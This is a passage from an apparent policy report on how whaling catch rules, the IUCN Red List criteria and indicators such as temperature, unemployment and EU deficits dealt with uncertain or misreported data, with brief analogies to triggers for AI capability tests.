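| Initial management stock | More than 20% above the MSY level | Generally 90% of MSY |
| Sustained management stock | Between 10% below and 20% above | 90% of MSY, with progressive cuts below the MSY level |
| Protection stock | More than 10% below | Zero |

Setting the limit at 90% of MSY gave a small buffer, but the buffer was the same for every stock, however uncertain the estimates were. Near the MSY level, a small difference in the estimated stock size could also change the catch limit a lot. Suppose a stock once had 100,000 whales and its MSY level is 60,000, which puts the protection line at 54,000. If one group of scientists estimates the current stock at 61,000, whalers can take 90% of MSY. If another group estimates 53,000, only 13% lower, whalers can take nothing.

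### Why the scientists could not agree

To classify a stock, scientists needed its current size and its MSY level, which they usually worked out from its original size. To set a catch limit, they also needed the MSY itself. Nobody had surveyed most stocks before whaling began, so scientists reconstructed the original sizes from old catch records and assumptions about births and deaths.

The MSY was no easier to estimate. A chapter by the fisheries scientist Geoff Kirkwood in *Global Trends* (Pikitch, Huppert and Sissenwine, 1997) describes later tests in which the Commission's scientists tried annual yields of 1%, 4% and 7% of the stock at its MSY level. For an MSY level of 60,000 whales, those yields range from 600 to 4,200 whales a year. Watching the stock for a few years would not narrow the range much, because a stock that grows by 2% a year takes ten years to grow by 22%, and a survey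 with an error of 20% could easily hide that growth. Commercial catch rates didn't solve the problem either. They were hard to interpret, as with northern cod, so the scientists later left them out of their tests.

The scientists updated their estimates every year, and the catch limits often swung widely, especially for stocks near the MSY level. By the early 1980s, according to Gambell, the Commission's Scientific Committee found it almost impossible to agree on classifications or catch limits for any stocks except protection stocks.

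The rule itself encouraged these disputes. Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, explain that the committee used all the available data to produce best estimates, which determined the catch limits. Two stocks with the same best estimate would get the same limit, even if one was known to within 5% and the other only to within 50%. The limit therefore depended on whose best estimate the committee accepted. Tillman writes that from 1974 the United States expanded its research on North Pacific whales to give the Commission assessments independent of Japan and the Soviet Union, the two countries whose factory ships hunted there.

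### What the rule achieved, and what politics undid

The rule did make the Commission manage each stock separately, and it ended legal commercial hunting of protection stocks by the countries that accepted the classification. The scientists could still agree on these stocks when they agreed on little else. As with the Pacific sardines, a crude estimate was good enough for a stock far below the threshold.

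But better estimates would not have made the regulations binding on every government. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government that objects to a new regulation within 90 days isn't bound by it. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, records that Norway objected when the Commission classified the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as a protection stock. The classification took effect in January 1986 but didn't bind Norway, which hunted these whales.

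Governments had also rejected clear scientific advice before 1974. For the 1964–65 Antarctic season, the whaling countries would not accept a limit as low as the scientists' findings justified, and the other countries would not vote for a much higher one. The Commission needed a special meeting in 1965 to resolve the deadlock.

In 1977 the Commission banned aboriginal hunting of bowhead whales off Alaska, after the scientists estimated that only 600 to 2,000 remained, down from 11,700 to 18,000 in 1850. After Eskimo whalers lobbied the US government, the Commission developed a separate policy for subsistence hunting. According to Gambell, that policy gave more weight to the communities' perceived dependence on whaling than to the state of the stock.

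*The 'moratorium'*, the IWC's own history of its 1982 decision, gives both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as reasons. The moratorium set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season, even for stocks in the top class, so a stock's classification no longer affected how many whales anyone could take under the Commission's rules. The uncertainty gave opponents of whaling a strong argument, but some would have opposed whaling however many whales there were.

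### A rule that expects bad data

The Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. Scientists working alone or in pairs developed five candidates, and in 1991 the committee recommended Justin Cooke's, with a minority dissenting. His procedure needs only the known catches for each year and at least one estimate of the stock's size from a sighting survey, with a measure of that estimate's precision.

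A computer program fits a very simple population model to these data. It estimates how far whaling has depleted the stock and how productive the stock is, and it allows for the possibility that the surveys are biased. Gambell describes in words how Cooke's original version turned the estimates into a catch limit. As a formula, it is:

catch limit = 3 × r × (D − 0.5) × N, if D is above 0.5

catch limit = 0, if D is 0.5 or less

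N is the current number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and r is the highest share that whalers could sustainably take each year. For 20,000 whales at 70% of their original number, with r at 2%, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 20,000 = 240. If D were 60%, the limit would be 120.

The Commission raised the cut-off from 50% to 54% when it adopted the procedure. This matches the old protection line for a stock whose MSY level is 60% of its original size, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the permitted catch now rises more gradually above the line. Under the 1974 rule, a stock 10% above the line was close to qualifying for the full catch, whereas under the new rule the permitted share keeps rising until the stock is back to its original size. A small error near the line therefore has a much smaller effect.

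The program calculates the limit for many combinations of depletion, productivity and survey bias instead of relying on a single best estimate. It weights each combination by its fit to the data and by starting assumptions, which gives a range of possible limits with a probability for each. Cooke's original version set the limit at the median of this range. The adopted version uses a fixed percentile, which the scientists chose so that in a specified simulation the median stock after 100 years would be 72% of its original size.

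Suppose that the rule used the 40th percentile and that only the stock's depletion was uncertain. The best estimate is that the stock is at 60% of its original size. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the 40th percentile is 58.7%, and the limit is about a fifth lower than it would be using the best estimate. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the 40th percentile is 53.7%, which is below the cut-off, so the limit is zero.

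Under the 1974 rule, a country that wanted to keep whaling could gain from arguing over uncertain data. The new rule gives it a reason to pay for a better survey, because doubt lowers the catch limit. If nobody has surveyed the stock for more than eight years, the limit starts to shrink towards zero. The program also gives each survey less weight than standard statistics would, so that one unusually high count can't raise the limit too much. Unlike the "cannot rule out" standard in AI, the rule specifies in advance how much a given amount of doubt will lower the limit.

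### A hundred years of simulated whaling

The scientists compared the five rules in computer simulations, because testing them on real whales would have taken a century. They created an imaginary stock whose true size they knew and generated survey results with realistic errors. They then used the rule being tested to set a catch limit from only those results and the catch records. The simulated whalers took their catch, and the process continued for 100 simulated years. The scientists repeated each trial at least 100 times.

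The Commission had three aims: stable catch limits, the highest sustainable catch and, most importantly, a low risk of depleting the stock below 54% of its original size. The scientists therefore recorded how far the limits varied, how much whalers caught and how small the stock became. They also measured how often a rule allowed whaling on a stock that was actually below the protection line, and how much that whaling delayed the stock's recovery.

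The easier trials used unbiased surveys every five years and stocks that began at 100%, 60% or 30% of their original size. In the harder ones, the scientists deliberately made the rule's assumptions wrong:

| What was wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surveys | Counts consistently too high or too low, or a bias that changed over time |
| Catch records | Missing or inaccurate early catches |
| Whale biology | The wrong age at maturity, or productivity that rose and fell in cycles |
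| Environment | Occasional epidemics, or a habitat that could support fewer and fewer whales |

They also combined the most damaging errors, since several could occur together. All five rules met the Commission's aims well enough to be suitable in principle. Their results differed modestly in the easy trials and much more when the data or biology departed from the rules' assumptions. The committee tried and failed to find an objective way to combine all the results into one ranking, but it judged that Cooke's rule did best overall.

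Kirkwood and Smith report that the rule did not necessarily perform better with a more realistic population model. The model only had to lead to safe catch limits, and a crude one could do that. The scientists therefore agreed that anyone who proposed a better model should first show that it did at least as well as the existing one in the full set of trials.

The simulations also exposed a serious failure in the basic rule, which assumes that all the whales in an area belong to one stock. Suppose a survey finds 10,000 whales and the rule allows a catch of 100. If 1,000 of the whales are a separate stock that stays near the coast, and the whalers hunt only there, they will take 10% of that stock every year instead of 1%. In simulations of a case like this, the rule didn't protect the coastal whales. The scientists therefore decided to divide the ocean into small areas and usually apply the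 rule to each one, unless research showed that a larger area was safe. In the example, the coastal limit would fall to about 10, or lower because a survey of a small area is less precise. They also decided to run new trials for each region before anyone used the rule there.

They found this problem because they thought to test for it. Kirkwood and Smith acknowledge that one can almost always imagine conditions under which a rule will fail, so testers have to judge which conditions are plausible. They suggest giving most weight to possibilities supported by data from the same species and region, and less to those based on other species or on theory alone. This weighting is sensible, but it can't help with an error that nobody has thought of.

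IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) noted that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. This matters because catch records are one of the rule's two inputs. If 20,000 whales remain and the records imply an original stock of 30,000, the stock seems to be at 67% of its original size and whaling can go ahead. If unreported catches mean the original stock was really 40,000, it is at 50% and needs protection. The trials had already included inaccurate catch histories, but the Commission asked the scientists to investigate the past data and test what the new findings meant for each species and region.

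### Accepted but not used

The same resolution accepted the new procedure as the main scientific part of a wider scheme for managing commercial whaling. It also confirmed, reasonably given the Soviet revelations, that nobody should use the procedure until the rest of the scheme was in place, including inspectors and observers who could detect false catch reports.

Governments then spent more than a decade negotiating over observers, DNA records of the whales killed, animal welfare and who would pay. They also disagreed about whether completing the scheme should end the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have ended the moratorium. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. A year later the Commission's working group reported that the talks were at an impasse.

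The method has had more influence outside whaling. Butterworth writes that managers of other marine resources have slowly but steadily taken up testing a whole rule by simulation, and cites a 2006 list of 17 resources. It could help with AI only if someone can simulate the relevant errors realistically.

Japan left the Commission in 2019 and has used the procedure for its own commercial whaling. That year, its Fisheries Agency calculated limits for sei and Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, and the agency's documents list limits for fin whales from 2023, which an outside panel reviewed. For the sei and Bryde's whales, Japan set the rule to aim for a final stock of 60% of the original size, instead of the Commission's 72%. A lower target allows larger catches from the same data. The simulations can show how much this increases the risk to the whales, but not how much extra risk is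 acceptable.

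## How do the IUCN Red List criteria work when data are poor?

The rule that replaced the 1974 whaling procedure needs a survey and a catch history for every stock, but most of the world's species have neither. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, still assesses which species are at risk of extinction, and has used numerical thresholds to do so since 1994. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IUCN's Red List covered 172,620 species by 2025 and classed 48,646 of them (28%) as threatened. Assessors can use many kinds of evidence, and the criteria slightly favour caution when the evidence is uncertain. A listing doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a mistaken one usually does less harm than a wrong quota or capital requirement.

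### From expert judgement to numbers

IUCN began listing threatened species in the early 1960s, and for about 30 years its categories depended heavily on experts' judgement. During the 1980s, people increasingly used the lists for policy and planning. Mace, Collar and colleagues say in *Quantification of extinction risk* that this use prompted IUCN to develop numerical criteria.

The biologists Georgina Mace and Russell Lande published the first proposal for the criteria in 1991. They defined three categories by the probability that a species would go extinct within a set time, and added criteria based on measures that are easier to estimate, such as population size. According to a background paper for CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, Mace and Lande thought their proposal best suited to vertebrates. Specialists in other groups of species then used it as a template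 at a workshop, and hundreds of scientists tested later drafts.

Extinction probabilities remain in the current criteria. A species is Critically Endangered if it has at least a 50% chance of extinction within 10 years, Endangered at 20% within 20 years and Vulnerable at 10% within 100 years. The first two periods are longer for species that breed slowly. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years implies:

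yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

This gives an annual extinction risk of about 6.7% for Critically Endangered, 1.1% for Endangered and 0.1% for Vulnerable. These levels differ so much that a rough estimate may be enough to tell the categories apart.

IUCN adopted the criteria in 1994 and published a revised version in 2001. The main changes are clear from comparing IUCN (1994) with IUCN (2012), a reissue of the 2001 text:

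| | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest decline that makes a species Vulnerable | 20% | 30%, or 50% if the causes are reversible, understood and over |
| Range small enough to make a species Vulnerable if a threat could quickly wipe it out | Typically under 100 km² | Typically under 20 km² |
| Uncertain estimates | Assessors may use the credible estimate that gives the highest risk | Assessors consider a range and take a "precautionary but realistic" attitude |
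| Species kept safe only by conservation work | A separate category, Conservation Dependent | No separate category |

Both versions say that "no formal justification" exists for the exact thresholds. The current guidelines, IUCN (2024), add that extinction risk is continuous, so any dividing line is a matter of judgement. They give practical reasons for some of the thresholds. For example, IUCN raised the lowest decline threshold from 20% to 30% to make it easier to distinguish a real decline from a normal fluctuation.

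### Five criteria, any one of which is enough

Assessors check each species against as many of the five criteria as the data allow. A species that meets any one criterion is listed as threatened, in the most serious category it qualifies for.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Decline over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 80% | 50% | 30% |
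| A, if the causes are reversible, understood and over | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| B. Small range: total extent, or area occupied | Under 100 km², or under 10 km² | Under 5,000 km², or under 500 km² | Under 20,000 km², or under 2,000 km² |
| C. Small and declining population (mature individuals) | Under 250 | Under 2,500 | Under 10,000 |
| D. Very small population (mature individuals) | Under 50 | Under 250 | Under 1,000, or a tiny range with a serious threat |
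| E. Calculated probability of extinction | 50% within 10 years or three generations | 20% within 20 years or five generations | 10% within 100 years |

Criterion B also requires two of three warning signs: a fragmented range or very few locations, a continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations. Criterion C requires either a fast enough decline, or a continuing decline at any rate combined with extreme fluctuations or a risky population structure, such as nearly all the animals being in one group.

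Assessors use criterion B more than any other, because it needs only a map and some evidence of what is happening to the habitat. But the result can depend heavily on the scale of the map. Suppose botanists know a plant from 30 widely separated sites and measure the area it occupies by counting the grid squares that contain it. With squares 500 metres wide, the area is 7.5 km², small enough for Critically Endangered. With 2-kilometre squares it is 120 km², which is in the Endangered range, and with 10-kilometre squares it is 3,000 km², too large for any threatened category. The 2001 criteria left the choice of scale to assessors. The guidelines now require 2-kilometre squares, so everyone measures the same thing, though that doesn't make 120 km² the true area.

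Letting any one criterion decide a listing makes up for missing data but causes more false alarms. Suppose each of four criteria detects 60% of threatened species and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the four together detect 97% of the threatened species (1 − 0.4⁴) but also flag 19% of the safe ones (1 − 0.95⁴). In practice the errors overlap, so both figures would be lower. Akçakaya and colleagues compare the approach to that of an emergency doctor who treats a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging all of them.

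### How good must the evidence be?

IUCN grades evidence by how directly it measures the quantity in question, and each criterion sets a minimum grade.

| Grade | Example | Weakest grade accepted for |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A count of every known adult | – |
| Estimated | Adult numbers calculated from singing males at sample sites | Population size (C and D), range size (B), rate of decline under C |
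| Inferred | A decline worked out from catch or trade statistics | Continuing decline under B, or under C with a risky structure or fluctuations |
| Suspected | A decline worked out from worsening habitat | Population decline under A |

If the evidence is below the minimum grade, the species does not meet the criterion, whatever the number. Projections of the future count as much as estimates of the past.

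A fall in catches, for example, counts as an inferred decline because people might just have fished less or taken their boats elsewhere. Assessors can treat the decline as estimated if they have data on fishing effort, the efficiency of the boats and where they worked. The same complications misled people about northern cod.

When the information is too poor to support any category, assessors can list a species as Data Deficient. IUCN discourages them from overusing this category, because a species that nobody has counted may still be visibly losing its only habitat. The share of species listed as Data Deficient has fallen over the past decade, which Akçakaya and colleagues think is probably due to better data and better guidance on when to use the category. The fall is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more biologists know.

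IUCN says that people shouldn't treat Data Deficient species as though they were not threatened, and that it may be appropriate to give them the same attention as threatened ones. These species also make the overall share of threatened species uncertain. If 28 of 100 species are threatened and 12 are Data Deficient, the true share could be anything from 28% to 40%. AI developers have usually added safeguards when they couldn't rule out a danger, whereas readers of the Red List decide for themselves whether to protect a Data Deficient species.

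### One bird, three categories

For most species with some data, assessors have a best estimate and a range around it. They must decide whether to leave out extreme values, and IUCN recommends keeping nearly all of them. They must also decide what attitude to take to risk. Assessors with a precautionary attitude list a species as threatened unless it is very probably safe, while those with an evidentiary attitude do so only when there is strong evidence that it is threatened.

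An imaginary forest bird has a generation length of four years, so three generations last 12 years. Counts at sample sites suggest 6,000 adults, but anything from 2,000 to 14,000 is plausible. The population seems to have fallen by 40% in 12 years, with a plausible range of 20% to 60%, and is still falling.

| Values used | Adults | Decline | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | 14,000 | 20% | Not threatened |
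| Best estimates | 6,000 | 40% | Vulnerable (A and C) |
| Most pessimistic | 2,000 | 60% | Endangered (A and C) |

The data are the same in every row, so the bird falls into three different categories only because the assessor's attitude to risk changes. IUCN wants every assessor for the global list to use the same setting for this attitude. It suggests a value between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the middle of a scale on which lower values are more precautionary. If 0.5 stands for the best estimates and 0 for the most pessimistic values, a setting of 0.45 gives 5,600 adults and a 42% decline, so the bird is Vulnerable.

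But the same guidelines say that when the plausible values span two or more threatened categories, the precautionary approach is to choose the more serious one, which would make the bird Endangered. The guidelines also tell assessors to set aside extreme or unlikely values first and to avoid worst-case reasoning, so the answer depends on whether a 60% decline counts as unlikely, and two careful assessors could disagree. Assessors must record the range of possible categories and their attitude to uncertainty in the supporting documents, but the list gives only one category.

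Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues published a method in 2000 that carries such ranges through all the criteria, and IUCN's software now includes it. The method makes the calculation consistent and requires assessors to state their attitude to uncertainty, but it can't determine which attitude is right.

Weak evidence can also lower a category. Suppose a thorough survey found 2,000 adults, but the 40% decline was only suspected from the poor state of the forest. The bird would be Vulnerable under criterion A, which accepts suspected declines. Criterion C does not accept them. If repeated counts had shown the same 40% decline, criterion C would make the bird Endangered, because its population is below 2,500 and would be falling by about 29% in two generations, above the 20% threshold. The Red List's minimum grades of evidence protect its credibility, but they can put a species in a less serious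 category because nobody has repeated the count. Under the newer whaling rule, by contrast, doubt reduces the permitted catch.

### Up at once, down after five years

A species that meets the criteria for a more serious category moves up without delay. It can move down only after it has met none of the criteria for its current category for at least five years. The five-year wait stops a species near a threshold from changing category with every new count, a problem with the whaling rule of 1974. A recovered species may therefore stay in the higher category for several years, a false alarm that IUCN accepts deliberately.

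The wait doesn't apply if the earlier classification was a mistake. If a new survey showed that the imaginary bird had always had 14,000 adults and a slow decline, IUCN could check it against every criterion and reclassify it without waiting.

Assessors must therefore say why a category changed. IUCN gives the example of a species that goes from 150 individuals to 400, past the threshold of 250 between Endangered and Vulnerable. If the known population grew by 200 and surveyors found another 50 animals, the change is "genuine", because growth alone would have taken the species past 250. If the known population grew by only 50 and surveyors found another 200, the change counts as new information. The guidelines have separate labels for errors and for revised criteria. Northern cod left the critical zone in 2023 because scientists lowered the limit, which would not have counted as a genuine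 improvement under IUCN's rules.

### Do the categories predict extinction?

Researchers have tested the Red List indirectly, and Akçakaya and colleagues summarise those tests. Waiting to see which species die out is not enough, because a listing may prompt people to save a species, and its survival then looks like a false alarm.

In one test, assessors classified pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. They put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, but their results varied a lot because they interpreted the same evidence differently when estimating the numbers. In another test, the criteria would have listed the passenger pigeon as threatened long before it disappeared from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century.

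Other researchers simulated species and applied the criteria early in each simulation. The criteria identified the species that later went extinct, and did so long in advance. This is useful evidence, but the simulations and the criteria come from the same theories about how populations grow and shrink, so this test could miss an error in those theories.

Studies comparing the criteria with other systems for rating extinction risk, including a 2005 study by Regan, Burgman and colleagues, have found fairly high agreement. Agreement doesn't prove that any of the systems is right, and the same is true of AI tests that rank models in the same order. The evidence on false alarms is less clear. The guidelines cite some studies that found criteria A to D more cautious than a full calculation of extinction risk, and others that found them not very cautious, particularly when data are limited.

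The people who judge this evidence favourably also helped to build the system. Most of the review's authors belong to IUCN's Species Survival Commission, the expert network behind the list. Its lead author chairs the committee that writes the guidelines and rules on petitions against listings, as he describes in *2023 Report of the Standards and Petitions Committee* (Akçakaya, 2024). The review still reports its most damaging result, the disagreement between assessors.

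Critics have questioned whether the criteria suit fish, insects and plants, for which population figures are often missing. Edgar (2025) also suggested measuring every decline over the same fixed period. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that assessors can list many of these species by range or habitat alone, and that a fixed period would understate the danger to long-lived animals. A turtle population with a 30-year generation that declines by 1% a year loses only 10% in a decade but 60% in three generations, and it takes far longer than a mouse population to recover. The reply on turtles is convincing, but few people were counting turtles 90 years ago, so the longer period requires more guesswork.

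### The dispute over commercial fish

At IUCN's 1996 congress, members raised concerns about how well the Red List criteria worked for commercially exploited marine species, and the congress ordered a review. A paper for CMS, the treaty on migratory species, says the review's main aim was to ensure the criteria suited a wide range of organisms, especially long-lived species and those under intensive management.

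The criteria were awkward to apply to fisheries. Suppose managers open a new fishery and aim to keep the stock at 60% of its original size, a normal way to get a large sustainable catch. If they reach that target within three generations, the stock has declined by 40%, which was enough to make the species Vulnerable under the 1994 rules even if hundreds of millions of fish remained. Criterion A treats a decline as a symptom of extinction risk, but in this case the managers planned the decline.

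The 2001 version eases the problem by setting higher thresholds for declines whose causes are reversible, understood and over. A 40% decline that meets those conditions is no longer enough to list a species as threatened. But managers must show that the conditions are met, and they can hardly say the cause is over if fishing continues at a rate the stock can't sustain. For northern cod in the 1980s, that test would have depended on the same assessments that managers used to set quotas, which overestimated the stock. Later studies found fairly good agreement between Red List status and fisheries assessments, which suggests that the criteria were of some use for fish.

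### What does a listing set off?

IUCN publishes a category but doesn't require any response to it. It says the category alone shouldn't decide conservation priorities, because cost, practical difficulty and the chance of success also matter. In the terms used for banks and fisheries, the Red List has an indicator and thresholds, but it becomes a trigger regime only when someone else adds a required response.

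More than 100 countries have published national Red Lists, often based on IUCN's criteria, and governments have used them to help decide which species to protect by law. Donors use Red List data to allocate money, and companies use them to assess the harm their projects might do.

Red List data can lead to trade restrictions through CITES, where they inform proposals to add species to the treaty's appendices or move them between appendices. A species in Appendix I, the strictest, is generally closed to international commercial trade. But a Critically Endangered listing doesn't ban trade automatically, because CITES has its own criteria and its member governments reconsider the evidence and vote on each proposal.

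Rough data are probably tolerated partly because a listing has such modest direct consequences. If a listing automatically closed a fishery, the fishery's owners would have good reason to contest every inferred decline and every choice between Vulnerable and Endangered. The 1996 dispute over commercial fish fits this explanation, although the criteria also had a real technical weakness for those species. There is also pressure to keep species on the list. Akçakaya and colleagues report controversies in which people feared that moving a species to a safer category would endanger the conservation work that had helped it.

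Under IUCN's rules for 2017–2020, contributors supply the data, assessors classify the species, at least one reviewer checks the result and IUCN staff make the final checks. The guidelines also forbid assessors to change their attitude to risk because a species is economically important or expensive to save. This keeps the cost of the response from influencing the measurement, whereas banks that estimated their own risks had a strong incentive to let it. IUCN can maintain this separation more easily because it neither pays for the response nor has to carry it out.

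## How do contested indicators become settled?

Assessors have used the Red List criteria for more than 30 years and can still put the same species in different categories. Some indicators are more settled, meaning that people who disagree about what to do still accept the number. Temperature, unemployment and the budget deficits of European Union (EU) governments all reached something like that state in different ways. Scientists made thermometers reliable by comparing them with one another, and labour statisticians agreed on a definition of unemployment. The EU had a deficit limit years before it had reliable figures. AI evaluators have begun some of the same work, but so far mostly on tests simpler than those a danger trigger needs.

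### Thermometers without a true temperature

Early thermometer makers had a circular problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could only measure with a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. People who measure a hidden quantity through a visible one have to know the law that connects the two, but they can't test that law without already knowing the hidden quantity.

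Thermometer makers began with two fixed points, marking 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divided the space between into equal parts. But the temperature of boiling water varies with the air pressure and the vessel, so a committee of the Royal Society recommended in 1777 that makers put the thermometer in the steam instead.

Thermometers with different liquids then matched at 0 and 100 but not in between. Course notes from NYU reproduce Chang's figures:

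| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right fluid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees. He reasoned that the mixture should be at 50 degrees, and the mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But this assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

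In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used a more modest test, that two thermometers of the same type should give the same reading in the same place. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air inside, so he used air as his standard. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this was not final proof, because someone could always think of another feature to vary. Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

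Regnault's measurements then helped produce a better standard. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat engines instead of the behaviour of any particular substance, and used Regnault's data to calculate his scale. He and James Joule later measured how far real gases depart from the ideal gas of the theory, which allowed scientists to correct the air thermometer. They made these measurements with ordinary thermometers, so the correction depended partly on imperfect instruments. This worked because the instruments were already accurate enough for each round of corrections to reduce the error. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

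### A definition of unemployment

Unemployment was disputed for a different reason. Suppose a woman lost her job a year ago, would start work tomorrow if someone offered it, and has stopped applying because nobody replies. Whether she is unemployed depends on what the word means, so the question can't be settled with better instruments.

In 1982 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets standards for the International Labour Organization (ILO), defined unemployed people as those who have no work, are available for work and have taken specific steps to find it, such as applying to employers. By this definition the woman is not unemployed. Countries specify the details. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office counts people aged 15 to 74 who had no job in the reference week, had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and were available for work.

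The Swiss office separately reports how many people have registered as unemployed. This matters because a government can shrink the register without anyone finding a job if it makes unemployment benefits harder to get. A household survey that asks people what they did last week is much harder to influence in this way.

The definition made it possible to measure unemployment, but people still disagree about who should be counted as unemployed. A hypothetical town has 600 people in work, 40 of whom have part-time jobs and want more hours. Another 40 people have no job and are looking for one, and 30 would like to work but have given up looking.

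| Who counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers only (the standard rate) | 40 ÷ 640 | 6.3% |
| Also people who have given up looking | 70 ÷ 670 | 10.4% |
| Also part-time workers who want more hours | 110 ÷ 670 | 16.4% |

All three rates are correct. A government will prefer the first and its opponents the third, but they can agree on how many people are in each group.

The statisticians have also changed the definitions. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization*, adopted in 2013, reviewed earlier texts from 1982, 1998 and 2008. It limits employment to work for pay or profit and puts growing food for one's own family in a separate category. A subsistence farmer who is looking for a paid job could go from employed to unemployed without any change in her life, much as northern cod left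 the critical zone when scientists lowered the limit.

### A 3% limit before reliable deficits

The EU's deficit rule is the closest of the three cases to an AI trigger, because governments measure their own deficits. Under a treaty that took effect in 1993, member states must avoid deficits above 3% of GDP. A higher deficit can start a formal procedure in which the other governments press the country to correct it.

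The EU set its deficit limit before much of the system for measuring deficits existed. Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) explains that governments reported under an older set of accounting rules until the end of 1999. ESA 95, which replaced those rules, applied from March 2000 but did not settle every case. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, could question a government's figures and reclassify transactions, but it had no power to audit the data, which governments compiled.

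In 2004 a new Greek government ordered an audit of the public finances, while Eurostat pressed its own questions about earlier years. Together they revised seven years of deficits:

| Year | Deficit first reported (% of GDP) | Revised deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

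In six of the seven years, the reported deficit was below the limit and the revised one was above it, so each was a missed crossing. Greece joined the euro during this period, in 2001. According to Eurostat, the change of accounting rules explains little of the revision for 1997 to 1999. Greece had left out military spending, overstated the surplus of its social security funds and overestimated its tax revenue.

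The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asked for something close to audit powers for Eurostat, but governments agreed to less. From 2005 Eurostat could make special "methodological visits" to a country with suspect data, but it had to keep to purely statistical questions, and governments had no general duty to give it all the information it asked for.

Eurostat used these powers on Greece more than on any other country, but they weren't enough. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) counts ten visits since 2004 and five public reservations about the data. In April 2009 Eurostat accepted a Greek deficit of 5.0% for 2008. Greece raised the figure to 5.6% on 2 October and, after a change of government, to 7.7% on 21 October. The Commission found that the Greek statistical service had reduced the hospital debts shown in its own survey,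 and that the state accounting office had supplied wrong figures for interest and other items. Greece had agreed to a detailed plan to improve its methods, but the Commission concluded that even full compliance would not have prevented deliberate misreporting.

The higher figure may also have been wrong. Half of the second October revision came from €2.5 billion of hospital debts that the finance ministry told the statistical service to record in 2008. The Commission received no evidence that the debts belonged in that year. An incoming government can gain from making its predecessor's deficit look large, and both of the big Greek revisions followed elections.

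In July 2010 governments finally gave Eurostat wider access. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (2010) lets it examine the accounts of every part of a country's government, from ministries to social security funds. Eurostat can do this only during methodological visits, which it may make only in exceptional cases where it has clearly identified a significant problem, so it still has no general power of audit.

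That autumn, Eurostat (2010) held back the Greek figures while it checked the source accounts with Greece's statistical office and Court of Auditors. The estimate of the 2009 deficit then rose from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%, the news agency MNI reported. The Eurogroup (2010), made up of the euro countries' finance ministers, noted that Eurostat had validated the data and that the Greek statistical authority that produced them was now independent. According to a summary on Parltrack, Eurostat judged that the quality of deficit reporting across the EU was still improving in 2019, though Eurostat was partly assessing its own work.

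Revisions as large as Greece's were extremely rare elsewhere, and the 2010 regulation describes most governments as having reported in good faith. But the 3% deficit limit gave every government near it a reason to understate its deficit, and Eurostat also declined to validate Italy's figures in March 2005.

### Which mechanisms did the work?

Six mechanisms could have helped to settle these indicators, and none of the three cases relied on all of them.

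| Mechanism | Temperature | Unemployment | EU deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed definition | Came after good thermometers | Made counting possible | Existed, but Greece misapplied it |
| Reference standards | Freezing and boiling points | None | Rulings on difficult cases, but no accounts with a known answer |
| Repeated measurement by different parties | Essential | Limited, since each country surveys its own people | Missing, since each government compiled its own accounts |
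| Published revisions | Helped scientists replace poor standards | Statisticians changed the definition openly | Exposed the errors, often years later |
| Scoring against outcomes | Indirect, through theories of heat | Little to score against | Partial, through changes in debt |
| A producer separate from the user | Mattered little | Protects against pressure for low figures | Missing in Greece until 2010 |

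The remedy that helped most depended on the cause of the dispute. Scientists disagreed about temperature because their instruments were poor, and comparing instruments fixed that. People disagreed about unemployment because the word was vague, so they needed a definition. The EU had a definition of the deficit, but the governments that produced the figures had a stake in the result. AI capability tests have all three problems, so one remedy is unlikely to be enough.

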